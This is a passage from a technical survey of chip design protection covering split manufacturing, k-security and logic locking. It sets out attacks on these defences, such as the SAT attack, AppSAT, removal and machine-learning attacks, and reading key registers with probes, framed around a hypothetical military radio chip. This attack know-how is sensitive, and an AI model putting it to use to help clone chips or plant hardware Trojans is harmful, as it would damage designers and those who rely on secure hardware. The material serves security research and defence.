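| Grouping by colour | c7552 | 13% | 2% | Under 10% in power, speed and area |
| Random routing blocks | Six ITC-99 circuits | 61% | 27–35% | 11–28% more wire, 2–10% more power |
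| Concerted wire lifting | c7552 | 98% | 0% | 17% more area, 9% more power |
| False circuit corrected in the BEOL | c7552 | 94% | 0% | Under 10% overall |

The rows start from different recovery rates because the teams used different cuts and attacks, so the table does not reliably show which defence is best. It also leaves out some manufacturing difficulties. Factories polish each layer flat, which works best when the wires are evenly spread, and moving many wires to another layer can make them less even. Feng and colleagues designed a version of wire lifting that keeps the density even. According to Perez and Pagliarini, it reduced an attacker's success on b18 only from 12.1% to 10.7%.

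### A key in the upper wiring

In 2019 Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues proposed a defence that does not depend on deceiving the attacker. They add key gates to the circuit, each of which passes its signal correctly only when an extra input has the right value. Small cells, each supplying a constant 1 or 0, provide these values through wires that run through the BEOL. The first foundry can see the key gates and the cells, but not which cell feeds which gate.

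If half of 128 key gates need a 1, there are about 2 to the power of 124 ways to assign the values, far too many to try. The designers must place the cells without regard to the gates they feed, or an attacker could infer the key from the distances between them. If they do this properly, the attacker can recover every ordinary wire and still lack the key. This makes the scheme's security easier to state than that of the other defences, because only the key has to stay secret.

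Most of the overhead comes from the key gates and their long wires, so it should matter less on a large chip than on a small one. The key is part of the wiring, so the chip doesn't need the tamper-proof memory that ordinary logic locking requires to store it. But anyone who strips a finished chip can read the key from the metal, so the scheme works only while the first foundry can't get one.

### An attacker who has the netlist

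The designers of all these defences assumed that the attacker would not have the netlist. An attacker who has the netlist and wants to alter a particular gate can compare it with the gates and wires he sees and look for where they match. If most of the wires are visible, he will probably find his target at once, and a hidden key would not stop him.

Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues designed a measure of security against this attacker, called *k*-security. The attacker tries to match every gate on the silicon with a gate of the same type in the netlist, so that each visible wire corresponds to a wire in the netlist. Often several matchings are possible. A gate in the netlist is *k*-secure if at least *k* different gates on the silicon could each be that gate in some matching. If all the candidates are equally likely, an attacker who picks one has a probability of at most 1/*k* of choosing the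 right gate.

In the corner of the radio chip, hiding all the wires leaves two AND gates that the attacker cannot tell apart, so *k* is 2 for each. The OR gate is the only one of its type, so its *k* is 1 and he can find it immediately. Suppose the designers leave one wire visible, from an AND gate to the OR gate. In the true circuit, ((*a* AND *b*) OR *c*) AND *d*, only the first AND gate feeds the OR gate, so the wire identifies both AND gates. That single visible wire lowers *k* to 1 for all three gates, which removes all the protection.

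Hiding every wire raises *k* to the number of gates of the circuit's rarest type, the highest it can be without extra gates. For c432, one of the small ISCAS-85 circuits, this was 48, and the layout needed 477% more wire. Designers can reduce the extra wire by protecting only the gates that matter most. A later method described in Perez and Pagliarini's survey adds dummy gates and wires, which could provide more OR gates when a circuit has only one.

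The 1/*k* limit also depends on where the gates are. If a gate's true neighbours lie close by, distance may make one of the 48 candidates much more likely than the others, and the number of candidates will overstate the protection. The designers therefore have to place the gates without regard to the hidden wires, which makes those wires longer. Perez and Pagliarini note that Imeson and colleagues did not test their defence against a proximity attack.

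Perez and Pagliarini also describe a defence that combines moving gates with lifting wires. Its designers did test it against an attacker who had the netlist and used a search program to work out which gate was which. For c432, one version of the defence reduced the measure of how many gates he could locate from 90% to 25%, with 75% more wire. Another reduced it from 78% to 10%, with 300% more wire. Protecting a chip from this attacker seems to require far more overhead than the 10% or so that most of the other defences add.

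The attacker can also alter all *k* candidates, which guarantees that he hits the right gate. But the other *k* − 1 changes take up space, use power and may make the chip fail its tests. Suppose *k* is 48 and the customer has a 5% chance of noticing each altered gate, independently of the others. Altering one gate gives the attacker about a 2% chance of hitting the target without discovery. Altering all 48 raises this to about 9%, but his best chance is about 15%, from altering around 20.

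The foundry might also alter a different candidate in each copy of the chip. Masks for a small chip usually carry many copies side by side, so this would need no extra masks. With 48 copies, each chip would contain only one change, and one in 48 would have it in the right place. That would be of little use for disabling a whole fleet of radios at once, but it might be enough for an intelligence service that needs only a few of them to leak their keys.

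If the customer had no chance of noticing an altered gate, the attacker could change all 48 without risk, and k-security would protect the chip only by making the attack take more work and space. The value of a high *k* therefore depends on how well the customer can inspect or test the finished chip.

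## Logic locking and the attack that finds the key

Unlike split manufacturing, logic locking needs only one foundry, which receives the complete layout. The designers add extra inputs to the circuit, and the chip computes correctly only when these inputs carry the right string of bits, called the key. The designers load the key into each chip after manufacture, so the foundry never handles it.

Roy, Koushanfar and Markov (2008) proposed the first version of logic locking in *EPIC*, short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits". Other papers call the technique logic encryption or logic obfuscation. For the next seven years, researchers mostly argued about where in the circuit to put the extra gates, until an attack appeared that could find the key for almost any placement.

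### Key gates

EPIC locks a circuit with XOR and XNOR gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they are the same. To add an XOR gate, a designer cuts a wire, inserts the gate and connects its other input to a key bit. The gate passes the signal unchanged if the bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. An XNOR gate does the reverse.

Part of the corner of the radio chip computes *y* = (*a* AND *b*) OR *c*. The designers could put one XOR gate after the AND gate, controlled by key bit *k*1, and another on the final output, controlled by *k*2. The locked circuit is then

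*y* = (((*a* AND *b*) XOR *k*1) OR *c*) XOR *k*2.

With the key 00, neither gate changes anything and the circuit works. The key 01 inverts every output. The key 10 gives the wrong answer whenever *c* is 0, and the key 11 does so whenever *c* is 1.

With this simple form of locking, the foundry could read the key from the gates, since every XOR gate would need a 0 and every XNOR gate a 1. EPIC therefore places inverters after some of the key gates. An XOR gate followed by an inverter behaves like an XNOR gate and needs a 1. The designers then move the inverters around the netlist so that the foundry cannot easily tell which ones belong to the lock.

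EPIC placed its key gates at random, subject to the circuit's speed limits, so errors from a wrong key may cancel out or never reach an output. In the example, the two inversions caused by key 11 cancel whenever *c* is 0. Later schemes used methods from chip testing to find the positions where a wrong key bit affects the output most. Chakraborty, Jayasankaran and colleagues report in *Keynote* that one of these schemes corrupted half the output bits, which is the ideal.

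Designers could in theory protect the circuit with a proper cipher instead of a few scattered gates, but the cipher would take up too much of the chip and slow it down too much, according to IIT Kanpur's *HOST 2015 Paper and Code Online*, a post by one of the inventors of the later attack. Even simple key gates add a lot of area and power to a small circuit. In a comparison in Pearce's lecture slides, *Reverse Engineering, Overbuilding, and Logic Locking* (2026), 64 randomly placed key gates added about 30% to the area and 45% to the power. On a large chip, the same 64 gates would add a much smaller percentage.

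### Activation

The key has to stay in the chip because the circuit needs it all the time. Storing it requires tamper-proof memory, which Knechtel and colleagues considered unfinished. Chakraborty and colleagues, however, point to existing products from Maxim Integrated and Altera that erase their contents when they detect tampering. These products hold at least a few kilobytes, and a lock needs only a few hundred bits.

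The simplest way to activate the chips is to ship them to a trusted site and load the key there. The EPIC scheme also lets the designer do it from a distance. It uses public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The designer locks the circuit with a common key, the same for every chip of that design, and builds her own public key into the layout.
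2. When a finished chip first receives power, it generates a random public and private key of its own.
3. The foundry reads the chip's public key and sends it to the designer.
4. She encrypts the common key with the chip's public key and signs the result with her private key.
5. The chip checks her signature, decrypts the common key and unlocks.

Each encrypted message works on only one chip, so the designer controls how many chips are activated. The original EPIC procedure contained an error. According to *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking* (Engels, Hoffmann and Paar, 2022), another team showed in 2009 that an attacker could use this error to retrieve the locking key, and EPIC's inventors corrected the procedure in 2010.

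### What locking promises, and what the foundry still sees

Locking is mainly a defence against overbuilding. A foundry can still make a thousand extra radio chips, but without the key they produce wrong outputs and nobody will buy them. Locking should also make a stolen layout less useful, since a thief who copies the circuit copies the lock with it. Some advocates add that an attacker who doesn't understand the circuit will have trouble finding a good place for a Trojan.

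The third promise is the weakest. Unlike the first factory in split manufacturing, the foundry sees every gate and wire, and it lacks only the key. It can probably find the key gates by following the wires from the key memory. A few hundred XOR gates spread through an encryption core might not hide the regular structure that revealed the core in Perez and Pagliarini's silicon experiment.

The foundry can also keep the layout file and work on the key for years, so the protection lasts only as long as the key is too hard to compute.

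### How the SAT attack works

An attacker cannot feasibly find a 128-bit key by trying every possible value. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ of them, and a computer testing a billion a second would need far longer than the age of the universe.

An attacker can do better with a working chip, which researchers call an oracle because it gives the right output for any input. In 2012 Rajendran and others used one to extract key bits one at a time, by choosing inputs that carried a single bit's effect to an output. In the example, setting *c* to 1 makes the OR gate output 1 whatever *k*1 is, so the final output depends only on *k*2. The same researchers then proposed placing key gates so that they interfere with one another, to stop attackers from isolating bits this way.

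Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, found a method that does not need to isolate the bits. It uses a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Any circuit can become such a formula. An AND gate with inputs *a* and *b* and output *z*, for instance, becomes three conditions that must all hold:

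(NOT *a* OR NOT *b* OR *z*) AND (*a* OR NOT *z*) AND (*b* OR NOT *z*).

The attacker obtains the locked netlist from the layout and proceeds as follows:

1. He writes a formula for two copies of the locked circuit. Both receive the same input *X*, but each has its own key, *K*A or *K*B.
2. He asks the solver for an input and two keys that make the copies disagree. At least one of the two keys must then be wrong.
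3. He applies that input to the oracle and records the true output *Y*.
4. He adds to the formula the condition that both keys must produce *Y* when the input is *X*. This rules out every key that gives the wrong answer, including all the keys the solver never looked at.
5. He repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solver proves that no input can make the copies disagree.

The attack never rules out the key the designers chose, because the oracle's outputs are the ones that key produces. When the loop ends, all the remaining keys produce the same output for every possible input, so any of them unlocks the chip, even if it differs from the designers' key.

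The small locked circuit has four possible keys. Suppose the solver first finds that the keys 00 and 10 disagree on the input 000 (*a*, *b* and *c* all 0). The working chip returns 0 for this input, but the keys 10 and 01 would both return 1, so the solver eliminates them.

That leaves 00 and 11, which give the same output whenever *c* is 0, so the solver needs an input with *c* set to 1 and picks 001. The working chip returns 1. Key 11 would have returned 0, so it is ruled out and only 00 remains. The solver then confirms that no input can separate any surviving keys, which ends the attack.

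| Key (*k*1 *k*2) | Output for 000 | Output for 001 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | Survives |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Removed by 000 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | Removed by 000 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | Removed by 001 |
| Working chip | 0 | 1 | |

For any input to this circuit, two of the four keys give one output and the other two give a different one. An attacker therefore can't be sure of the key after one query, but two queries are enough.

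Other researchers had a similar idea at about the same time. *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (February 2015) attacked camouflaged chips, whose gates look alike under a microscope. An unidentified gate is mathematically much like an unknown key bit, so the same kind of attack works on both. The attack identified the disguised gates within minutes.

### What it broke

Subramanyan and colleagues tested six published locking schemes on a total of 441 locked circuits and recovered the key for 418, or 95%. For the rest, they offered another program that can reveal some of the key bits. Chakraborty and colleagues note that 250 queries or fewer were enough for 90% of the circuits. Larger locks did not help much, as the attack still worked in cases where the designers had allowed 50% extra area for the lock.

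The attack is also fast. Pearce reports that it needs 19 queries and 0.4 seconds for a circuit with 64 randomly placed key gates, and 26 queries and 0.7 seconds when the gates interfere with one another, though the slide labels these figures as extrapolated.

These are mostly small circuits. Hu, Beerel and Nuzzo, who also say that finding a key takes seconds, complain that researchers usually judge both attacks and defences on small benchmarks. Commercial chips are far larger, and solvers can slow down badly as formulas grow. But an attacker seldom has to solve the whole chip at once. Each output depends only on the gates that feed it, so the attacker can cut the netlist into pieces and work on the key bits in each. The small benchmarks probably make the attack look somewhat faster than it would be on a real product, but that is no reason to think a real product would be safe.

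### Why so few queries are needed

A lock with 192 key bits has about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible keys. In *Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, Zhong and Guin (2022) report that the attack found the key to such a lock on c880, one of the ISCAS-85 circuits, in 76 rounds.

They explain that each query produces an equation in the key bits. In the worked example, the attacker learns from the answer to 000 that *k*1 XOR *k*2 is 0, so the two bits are equal. He learns from the answer to 001 that *k*2 is 0. He now has two equations for two unknowns and can solve them without considering keys one at a time.

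An equation of this kind typically removes about half of the remaining keys. Chakraborty and colleagues work through a three-bit lock in which the number of possible keys falls from eight to four, then two, then one. If every query removed exactly half, finding a 128-bit key would take 128 queries. Each extra key bit doubles the number of keys but adds only about one query, so a longer key adds little protection.

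Zhong and Guin tested this on nine single-output pieces of benchmark circuits, adding one key gate at a time. The number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the length of the key, though a longer key sometimes took fewer rounds to find. One piece of c432 took 138 rounds with 76 key bits but 98 with 77.

This happens because some answers reveal much more than others. An OR gate outputs 1 if either or both of its inputs are 1, but it outputs 0 only if both are 0, which lets the attacker treat the logic behind each input as a separate, smaller problem. In one of Zhong and Guin's examples, with 15 wrong keys, a query that returned 1 removed two of them and a query that returned 0 removed the other 13. An extra key gate can by chance lead the solver to a revealing input sooner.

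Circuits with many outputs are easier still, because a single query returns many bits. The table compares four whole circuits with the largest part of each that feeds a single output. Each round normally uses one query, but the last round only confirms that no useful query is left.

| Circuit | Outputs | Key bits, whole circuit | Rounds | Key bits, single-output part | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
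| c432 | 7 | 80 | 24 | 21 | 27 |
| c880 | 32 | 192 | 76 | 50 | 80 |
| c1908 | 25 | 220 | 110 | 92 | 123 |
| c5315 | 123 | 231 | 55 | 78 | 60 |

Zhong and Guin claim in their abstract that the attack can break "any locking scheme" in a number of rounds proportional to the key length. That claim is too strong, because their measurements cover XOR and XNOR locks, and they also discuss existing locks in which each query removes only one wrong key.

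An attack that needs few queries can still be slow, because the solver may take a long time to find the next one. Multipliers are hard for SAT solvers, so Subramanyan and colleagues left the multiplier c6288 out of their study. Zhong and Guin locked part of c6288 with 55 key bits. The attack needed 45 queries but took 1,189 seconds, about 20 minutes.

Around 95% of that time was spent on the last step, proving that no further input could separate the surviving keys. The solver had found all 45 queries within a minute. An attacker who stopped then would have had a correct key without knowing it was correct, and could have gained confidence by testing it on a few thousand random inputs. A circuit that is hard only at the last step therefore gives less protection than the total time would lead one to expect.

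### Reaching the logic inside the chip

The circuits in these experiments have no memory, so their outputs depend only on their current inputs. A real chip contains many registers, which store values from one clock tick to the next. Most of its key gates sit between registers, where the attacker cannot set the inputs or see the outputs through the chip's ordinary pins.

Chipmakers normally build in a scan chain, which lets them reach the registers to test a chip after manufacture. In test mode, it connects the registers into one long line. The tester shifts in any values she likes, lets the clock tick once, and shifts the results out. An attacker who can use the scan chain can treat everything between the registers as a circuit without memory, as the SAT attack requires.

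With 10,000 registers in the chain, each query requires shifting about 10,000 bits, because the attacker can shift out one answer while shifting in the next input. At 10 million bits a second, 250 queries would take only about a quarter of a second.

The obvious response is to disable the scan chain before selling the chip, though that makes it harder to diagnose chips that fail in service. A SAT attack is still possible without the scan chain, although people designing locks for circuits with registers had assumed otherwise, as Kasarabada, Chen and Vemuri observe in *On SAT-Based Attacks On Encrypted Sequential Logic Circuits*. Shamsi, Li and colleagues (2019), in *IP Protection and Supply Chain Security through Logic Obfuscation*, describe a version that works through the ordinary pins. It lays out copies of the circuit for several successive clock ticks, as if they were one long circuit,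 and searches for a sequence of inputs on which two keys produce different outputs. It recovered the keys of large benchmark circuits over up to tens of ticks, but much more slowly.

Blocking the scan chain is therefore worth doing. If a chip's locked parts affect its pins only after thousands of clock cycles, the chip might be quite hard to attack this way, though that depends on the circuit and the designer would have to check.

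### Where the working chip comes from

If the chip is used in a phone or games console, the attacker can buy an oracle in a shop. He needs only one, because nearly all locking schemes use the same internal key for every chip of a design. EPIC uses a separate message for each chip, but the logic still needs the common key to work. Someone who recovered that key could make a new version of the chip with the right values wired in permanently.

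*Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) makes the usual assumption that an attacker can buy a working chip to use as an oracle. This assumption fits the radio chip poorly because the chip is not for sale. When the foundry makes the first batch, there may be no working chip anywhere. Without one, the foundry could not run the SAT attack in time to use the key to plan a Trojan for that batch.

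The maker's position worsens over time. Engels and colleagues mention insiders as another source of unlocked chips, and a military radio can also be captured, lost or sold on by an ally. An order of five thousand chips gives an attacker fewer chances than fifty million phones do, but the radios may stay in service for decades, and the attacker needs only one unlocked chip. A foundry that kept the layout could then recover the design or prepare a Trojan for the next order.

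An attacker without a chip may still be able to find the key from test data. Designers give whoever tests the chips a list of inputs and the correct responses. If they prepare the list for a chip that already holds its key, it amounts to a set of oracle answers. Pearce describes an attack that used such lists to find the keys of all eleven circuits tested, each with 32 key gates. For one circuit, 10% of the test data was enough. The simple remedy, which apparently costs little, is to test the chips while they are still locked and activate them afterwards.

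The structure of the locked netlist also reveals some information about the key. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a program that guesses a key, runs the design software again and checks how closely the result resembles the real netlist. It got about 65% of the key bits right on randomly placed gates, a modest improvement on the 50% expected from blind guessing. With a 128-bit key, about 45 bits would still be wrong, and the attacker would not know which ones.

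More seriously, the function of the radio chip's most sensitive block may not be secret. If the chip uses a published cipher, anyone can write software that gives the correct output for any input and key. An attacker who had worked out which wires carry the cipher block's inputs and outputs could use that software as the oracle, without needing to steal a radio. Locking protects unusual circuits better than standard ones, whose function an attacker can look up.

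The SAT attack is thus less likely against a low-volume military chip than against a phone chip, and would come later. But a lock is also less useful to the military chip's maker. Few people would buy surplus military radio chips, so overbuilding is probably a minor worry, and a lock does little to stop a Trojan in a block the foundry can recognise. The M-code GPS programme kept its military features out of the chip until after manufacture. This takes more work than adding key gates, but it withholds the features themselves from the foundry, whereas a lock would withhold only a key of a few hundred bits.

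## What became of logic locking after the SAT attack

The SAT attack succeeds because each answer from a working chip rules out a large share of the possible keys. By 2016, a year after the attack appeared, researchers had designed locks in which each answer rules out only one key, so the attack needs too many queries to be feasible. But a chip with one of these locks works almost perfectly even with a wrong key, so a pirate may not need the attack.

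### One wrong key per query

SARLock, one of the 2016 designs, adds a comparator that inverts the circuit's output whenever the input bits match the key bits, and logic that blocks the inversion if the key is correct.

Suppose the designers lock *y* = (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* this way, with 101 as the right key. The key 000 then gives a wrong output only for the input 000, the key 001 only for the input 001, and so on for the other wrong keys. Each query removes at most one of the seven wrong keys, so the attacker needs seven queries.

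For an *n*-bit key, the SAT attack needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries, while the lock takes only 3*n* + 2 gates, according to Chakraborty and colleagues. A 20-bit key therefore requires 62 gates and 1,048,575 queries. If each query takes a millisecond, as on the chip with 10,000 registers described earlier, the attacker spends about 17 minutes on queries, plus the solver's time, so 20 bits are too few. With 64 bits, the queries alone would take more than 500 million years.

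A key long enough to stop the SAT attack also makes the lock nearly harmless to a pirate who skips the attack and loads a random key. With a 20-bit lock, the chip then gives a wrong output for one input in 1,048,576. If the circuit handles 100 million random inputs a second, it makes about 95 errors a second, enough to spoil many products. With a 64-bit lock, it makes about one error every 5,800 years.

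Anti-SAT, from the same year, lets the designer choose between these extremes. It takes a function *g* of *n* input bits and a key in two halves, *K*1 and *K*2, and computes

*Y* = *g*(*X* XOR *K*1) AND NOT *g*(*X* XOR *K*2).

The lock inverts a wire in the circuit whenever *Y* is 1. If the two halves of the key are equal, *Y* is always 0 and the circuit works. Let *N* be 2ⁿ and let *p* be the number of inputs for which *g* outputs 1. The SAT attack then needs at least

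*N*(*N* − 1) / (*p*(*N* − *p*))

queries. With *n* = 20 and *p* = 1, this comes to 1,048,576, and a wrong key again spoils at most one input. If *g* outputs 1 for half of all inputs, a typical wrong key inverts the wire about a quarter of the time, but the minimum falls to four queries.

### Good enough to sell

Designers tried compound locks, in which ordinary XOR key gates corrupt the outputs and a comparator resists the SAT attack. Shamsi, Meade and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Approximation Resiliency of Logic Locking and IC Camouflaging Schemes* that an attacker can separate the two components.

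Their program, AppSAT, runs the SAT attack but pauses every 12 rounds to test its current key on 50 random inputs. It adds any failures to the formula as new conditions and stops once the key has repeatedly passed these checks. By then it has usually solved the XOR gates, leaving only the comparator. In tests on 71 benchmark circuits that combined Anti-SAT with random XOR gates, it recovered the XOR part of the key exactly in 68, and never needed more than 1,200 queries. In the other three it produced a very close approximation.

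The pirate can also remove the last errors without finding the right key, by building three copies of the circuit, giving each a different wrong key and taking a majority vote. Each key fails on a different input, so at least two copies are always right. This triples the size of the locked block and requires new masks, which may make it too expensive for someone who only wants to sell surplus chips.

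Many buyers would not care about the errors anyway. *On the Limitations of Logic Locking the Approximate Circuits* finds that chips designed to tolerate small mistakes, such as neural-network accelerators, can still give acceptable results when unlocked with the wrong key. Errors would matter more in a weapon's guidance computer, especially if the designer had chosen which inputs fail.

### How far the trade-off goes

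Shamsi and Meade's team also asked how many queries a lock could demand if every wrong key caused plenty of errors. Each wrong key spoils some set of inputs, and a query exposes the key if it falls in that set. The attacker therefore needs a group of inputs that includes at least one from every set. If the circuit has *n* inputs and *l* key bits, and each wrong key spoils *X* inputs, a known theorem puts the smallest such group at no more than

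(2ⁿ + 2ˡ) × ln *X* / *X*.

With 20 inputs, 20 key bits and wrong keys that each cause errors on 1% of inputs, the limit is about 1,850 queries, compared with a million for SARLock. The attacker could also choose inputs at random. Each random input has a 1% chance of exposing any given one of these keys, so 2,000 would almost certainly expose them all. For a 128-bit key, 10,000 would be enough.

This limits the number of queries but not the computing time. A solver may still take far too long to find a key that fits all the answers, and several later defences depend on that.

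Shamsi, Pan and Jin (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking*, used machine learning theory to prove a broader result. For large classes of circuits, no lock can make even a good approximation exponentially hard to find if the attacker has a working chip. Some functions are simple enough to learn from examples of their inputs and outputs, and a lock does not change those examples. The paper also proved that a lock can prevent exact recovery with a reasonable increase in circuit size. This gives some grounds for optimism to a designer who needs only that, but a pirate will often accept an approximate copy.

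In *Resolving the Trilemma in Logic Encryption* (2019), Zhou, Rezaei and Shen add that an attacker must not be able to find the lock in the netlist. They describe a conflict between making the lock robust, hiding it well and keeping it efficient.

### Cutting out the lock

SARLock is easy to find because a 20-bit comparator outputs 1 for only about one in a million random inputs, while most wires in a circuit change far more often. An attacker can simulate the netlist, look for a wire that almost never changes and feeds an XOR gate, and fix it at 0, which disables the lock whatever the key. In *Removal Attacks on Logic Locking and Camouflaging Techniques*, Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues (2017) examined Anti-SAT and a related scheme for weaknesses of this kind. AppSAT can also identify the right wire, and did so on every benchmark its inventors tried.

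Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL), introduced in 2017, is meant to make removal useless by building errors into the circuit. The designers of the small circuit might choose 101 as the secret and alter the logic so that it gives the wrong output for the input 101. A separate restore unit inverts the output whenever the input matches the key. With the key 101, the two changes cancel out, but with the key 000, the chip is wrong for both 101 and 000. An attacker who cuts out the restore unit still has a circuit that is wrong for 101.

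Altering the output for only one input gives little protection, so designers can instead alter it for every input that differs from the secret in exactly *h* bits. The table applies the formulas of Chakraborty and colleagues to a 20-bit key.

| *h* | Inputs left wrong after removal | Share of all inputs | Queries for the SAT attack, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.02% | 4,000 |
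| 5 | 15,504 | 1.5% | 64 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 18% | 4 |

A longer key improves the choices, but the conflict remains.

SFLL also had a more practical flaw. The locking tool created the errors by adding a comparator with the secret built in, and the design software did not fully merge this comparator with the surrounding gates. *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (2018) presents a program that looks for gates behaving like such a comparator and works out the secret from them. The program defeated 65 of the more than 80 locked benchmark circuits it was tested on. The paper also introduces "key confirmation", which takes hints about the key from the netlist and uses a working chip to determine the rest. This lets a SAT attack succeed against locks designed to resist it.

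SFLL's inventors had called it provably secure. According to Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking*, the inventors' definition of security covered only attackers who run SAT attacks, and did not define a SAT attack precisely. It did not cover an attacker who reads the secret from the structure of the netlist. Later versions of SFLL remove logic from the circuit instead of adding a comparator, which should leave such an attacker much less to find.

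### What the design software leaves behind

Other schemes also relied on the design software to hide the lock. After the locking tool adds its gates, the software rearranges the netlist to make it smaller and faster. Designers hoped this would blend the lock into the circuit, but the attacker can run the same kind of software.

SCOPE, an attack summarised in *CAC 2.0* (2024), sets one key bit to 0 and then to 1, and uses synthesis software to simplify the circuit each time. The wrong value often leaves a different amount of logic than the correct one, so comparing the two results can reveal the bit. The attack needs neither a working chip nor training examples.

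*Advanced Hardware Protection Mechanisms* (Costa de Almeida, 2025) describes two further attacks. The first runs the locked netlist through commercial design software several times with different targets, such as a maximum delay of 990 picoseconds and then 496. Each version computes the same function but has a different structure, so a clue hidden in one may be visible in another. The second, RESAA (2025), targets compound locks, which may be no stronger than their parts if an attacker can tell the parts apart. RESAA identifies the type of lock, finds the critical gate where the SAT-resistant part meets the rest, splits the netlist there and attacks each part with a suitable method.

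Machine-learning attacks use examples to learn how a locking tool changes a circuit. Adding a key gate and then optimizing the circuit usually changes only a few neighbouring gates. SAIL trains a neural network on netlists from before and after this step, then tries to undo the changes in the target netlist and read the key from the original gates. Against randomly placed XOR gates, it recovered up to 94% of the key bits when the changes reached one layer of logic, but only about 49% when they reached three.

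Some designers replaced XOR gates with multiplexers, switches that connect one of two wires depending on a key bit. A multiplexer looks the same whichever key value is correct. But only one of the two wires fits the rest of the circuit, and a neural network called MuxLink can often identify it, much as a proximity attack infers a hidden wire from its surroundings.

*HyLock* reports results for the MuxLink attack on 15 benchmark circuits with 128-bit keys. Against D-MUX, a multiplexer lock designed to resist machine learning, MuxLink got an average of 112 bits right. HyLock lowered that average to 90 by making random changes to the surrounding gates that preserve their function. Random guessing would get 64. The results varied widely between circuits, with the score falling from 126 to 70 on one and rising from 117 to 120 on another.

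These attacks need no working chip, but they seldom recover the whole key by themselves. If 112 of 128 guessed bits are right and the attacker does not know which, the 16 wrong bits could be any of about 10²⁰ combinations. A foundry that later obtained a radio containing a working chip could combine its guesses with the chip's actual outputs.

### Leaving part of the chip blank

Beerel and colleagues found a provably secure construction in the universal circuit, which its owner can program to behave like any circuit up to a given size. The foundry learns only the size. However, universal circuits are large, and the team proved that any smaller lock meeting its definition would have to rely on a cryptographic assumption, meaning a widely held belief that some problem is hard to solve. They knew of no existing scheme that relied on one.

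Chip designers can similarly withhold a sensitive block from the foundry by replacing it with programmable fabric, the blank grid of configurable logic found in an FPGA. This is called redaction. After manufacture, the designer configures the grid by loading a file called a bitstream, which serves as the key. The radio chip's makers could leave out the cipher this way, as the M-code programme left out its military features, so a foundry looking for the encryption core to attack would find only the blank grid.

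Redaction takes more area and adds more delay than ordinary locking, because programmable logic is larger and slower than fixed gates. Using it for an entire chip would lose most of the benefit of making a custom one. *ARIANNA* (2025) describes a program that chooses which blocks to replace and fits the programmable fabric to them, and notes that the choice of fabric can change the overhead drastically without affecting security. *NuRedact* (2026) replaces the fabric's regular grid with an uneven one tailored to the design.

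Attackers can also sometimes learn what the fabric hides. An attack called FuncTeller uses a working chip to learn what the missing block does, without recovering the original bitstream. Another, MANTIS, uses machine learning to produce approximate bitstreams with error rates of 10% to 20%. Simple blocks are the most exposed, because Shamsi, Pan and Jin's impossibility result applies to functions that an attacker can learn from examples, however the designer hides them.

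With TRAP (transistor-level programming), the design's owner programs individual transistors after manufacture, so a standard SAT attack has no gates to describe in its formula. In *A TRAP for SAT*, Fowler, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) wrote a version of the attack that models each transistor as a switch. They showed that an attacker can run it, but its formulas become so complicated that it defeats only the most trivial designs.

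This result suggests that the computing problem is hard, but it does not prove security, and a better model of the fabric might make the formulas easier to solve. Other researchers can look for such a model using the tools the team released. The result also applies only to the SAT attack. A method that ignores the fabric's internals, such as FuncTeller, might get further on a small block.

### Other ways to build a lock

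Another way to slow down the solver is to borrow from cryptography. Saha, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty's *Systematic Design and Efficient Automated Implementation of Logic Locking* describes LoPher, a 2020 scheme that builds gates out of pieces of a block cipher, a standard method of encrypting data in fixed-size chunks. Fixing some of a piece's inputs makes it act as an ordinary gate, such as NAND. The three researchers knew of no successful attack on LoPher, and they predicted that the older, ad hoc locks "will eventually be broken".

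Their 2025 framework, MIDAS, analyses a circuit to find good positions for a lock, then applies any of six techniques, old or new. The team used it to lock a processor core based on RISC-V, an open standard for processors. Locks in the chosen positions took longer to attack than the same locks placed at random. MIDAS makes locking easier to use, but better positions cannot repair a scheme that attackers can recognise from its structure.

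*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) finds that designers still have to trade resistance to attack against corruption and overhead. Dynamic locking changes the corruption from one clock cycle to the next, so an attacker has no fixed set of bad inputs to correct. But *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) points out that if the lock acts only at the circuit's outputs, an attacker can take the signals just before they reach it. Removal, the attack that defeated SARLock, remains the main threat to the netlist.

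A lock can also create a new weakness. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* applies three kinds of lock to open-source encryption circuits and considers an attacker who deliberately loads a wrong locking key. One well-chosen locking key could expose more than 70% of the bits of the encryption key. If the attacker also controlled other inputs, they could get the whole encryption key. The makers of the radio chip would need to stop anyone from loading a new locking key after activation.

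### Reading the key from the chip

Even a mathematically perfect locking scheme needs its key in the chip. *The Key is Left under the Mat* argues that this requirement undermines every scheme.

Engels, Hoffmann and Paar develop the objection in the critique that also recounts EPIC's early error. A chip normally takes a cipher key out of protected memory, uses it briefly and erases the copy. But a locking key has to stay in ordinary registers for as long as the chip is running, because the key gates need it constantly, so an attacker doesn't have to read it at a particular moment.

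Finding those registers should also be fairly easy for a foundry. The registers receive data only from the key memory, and only when the chip starts up, so an engineer with the layout can trace the wires from the memory to them. Foundries already own equipment for reading signals inside faulty chips, including fine needles, electron beams and lasers that work through the back of the silicon. Like the SAT attack, this attack requires one unlocked chip.

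EPIC's separate activation message for each chip does not solve the problem, because it relies on random keys that the chip generates. Engels and colleagues suggested that a foundry could finish the customer's order and then use ordinary mask-repair tools to cut the wire carrying the random bits and connect it to a fixed voltage. Every surplus chip would then generate the same keys, and one valid message would unlock them all. They based this attack on the known abilities of foundries and did not carry it out. They concluded that current locking would "most likely never succeed against a determined adversary".

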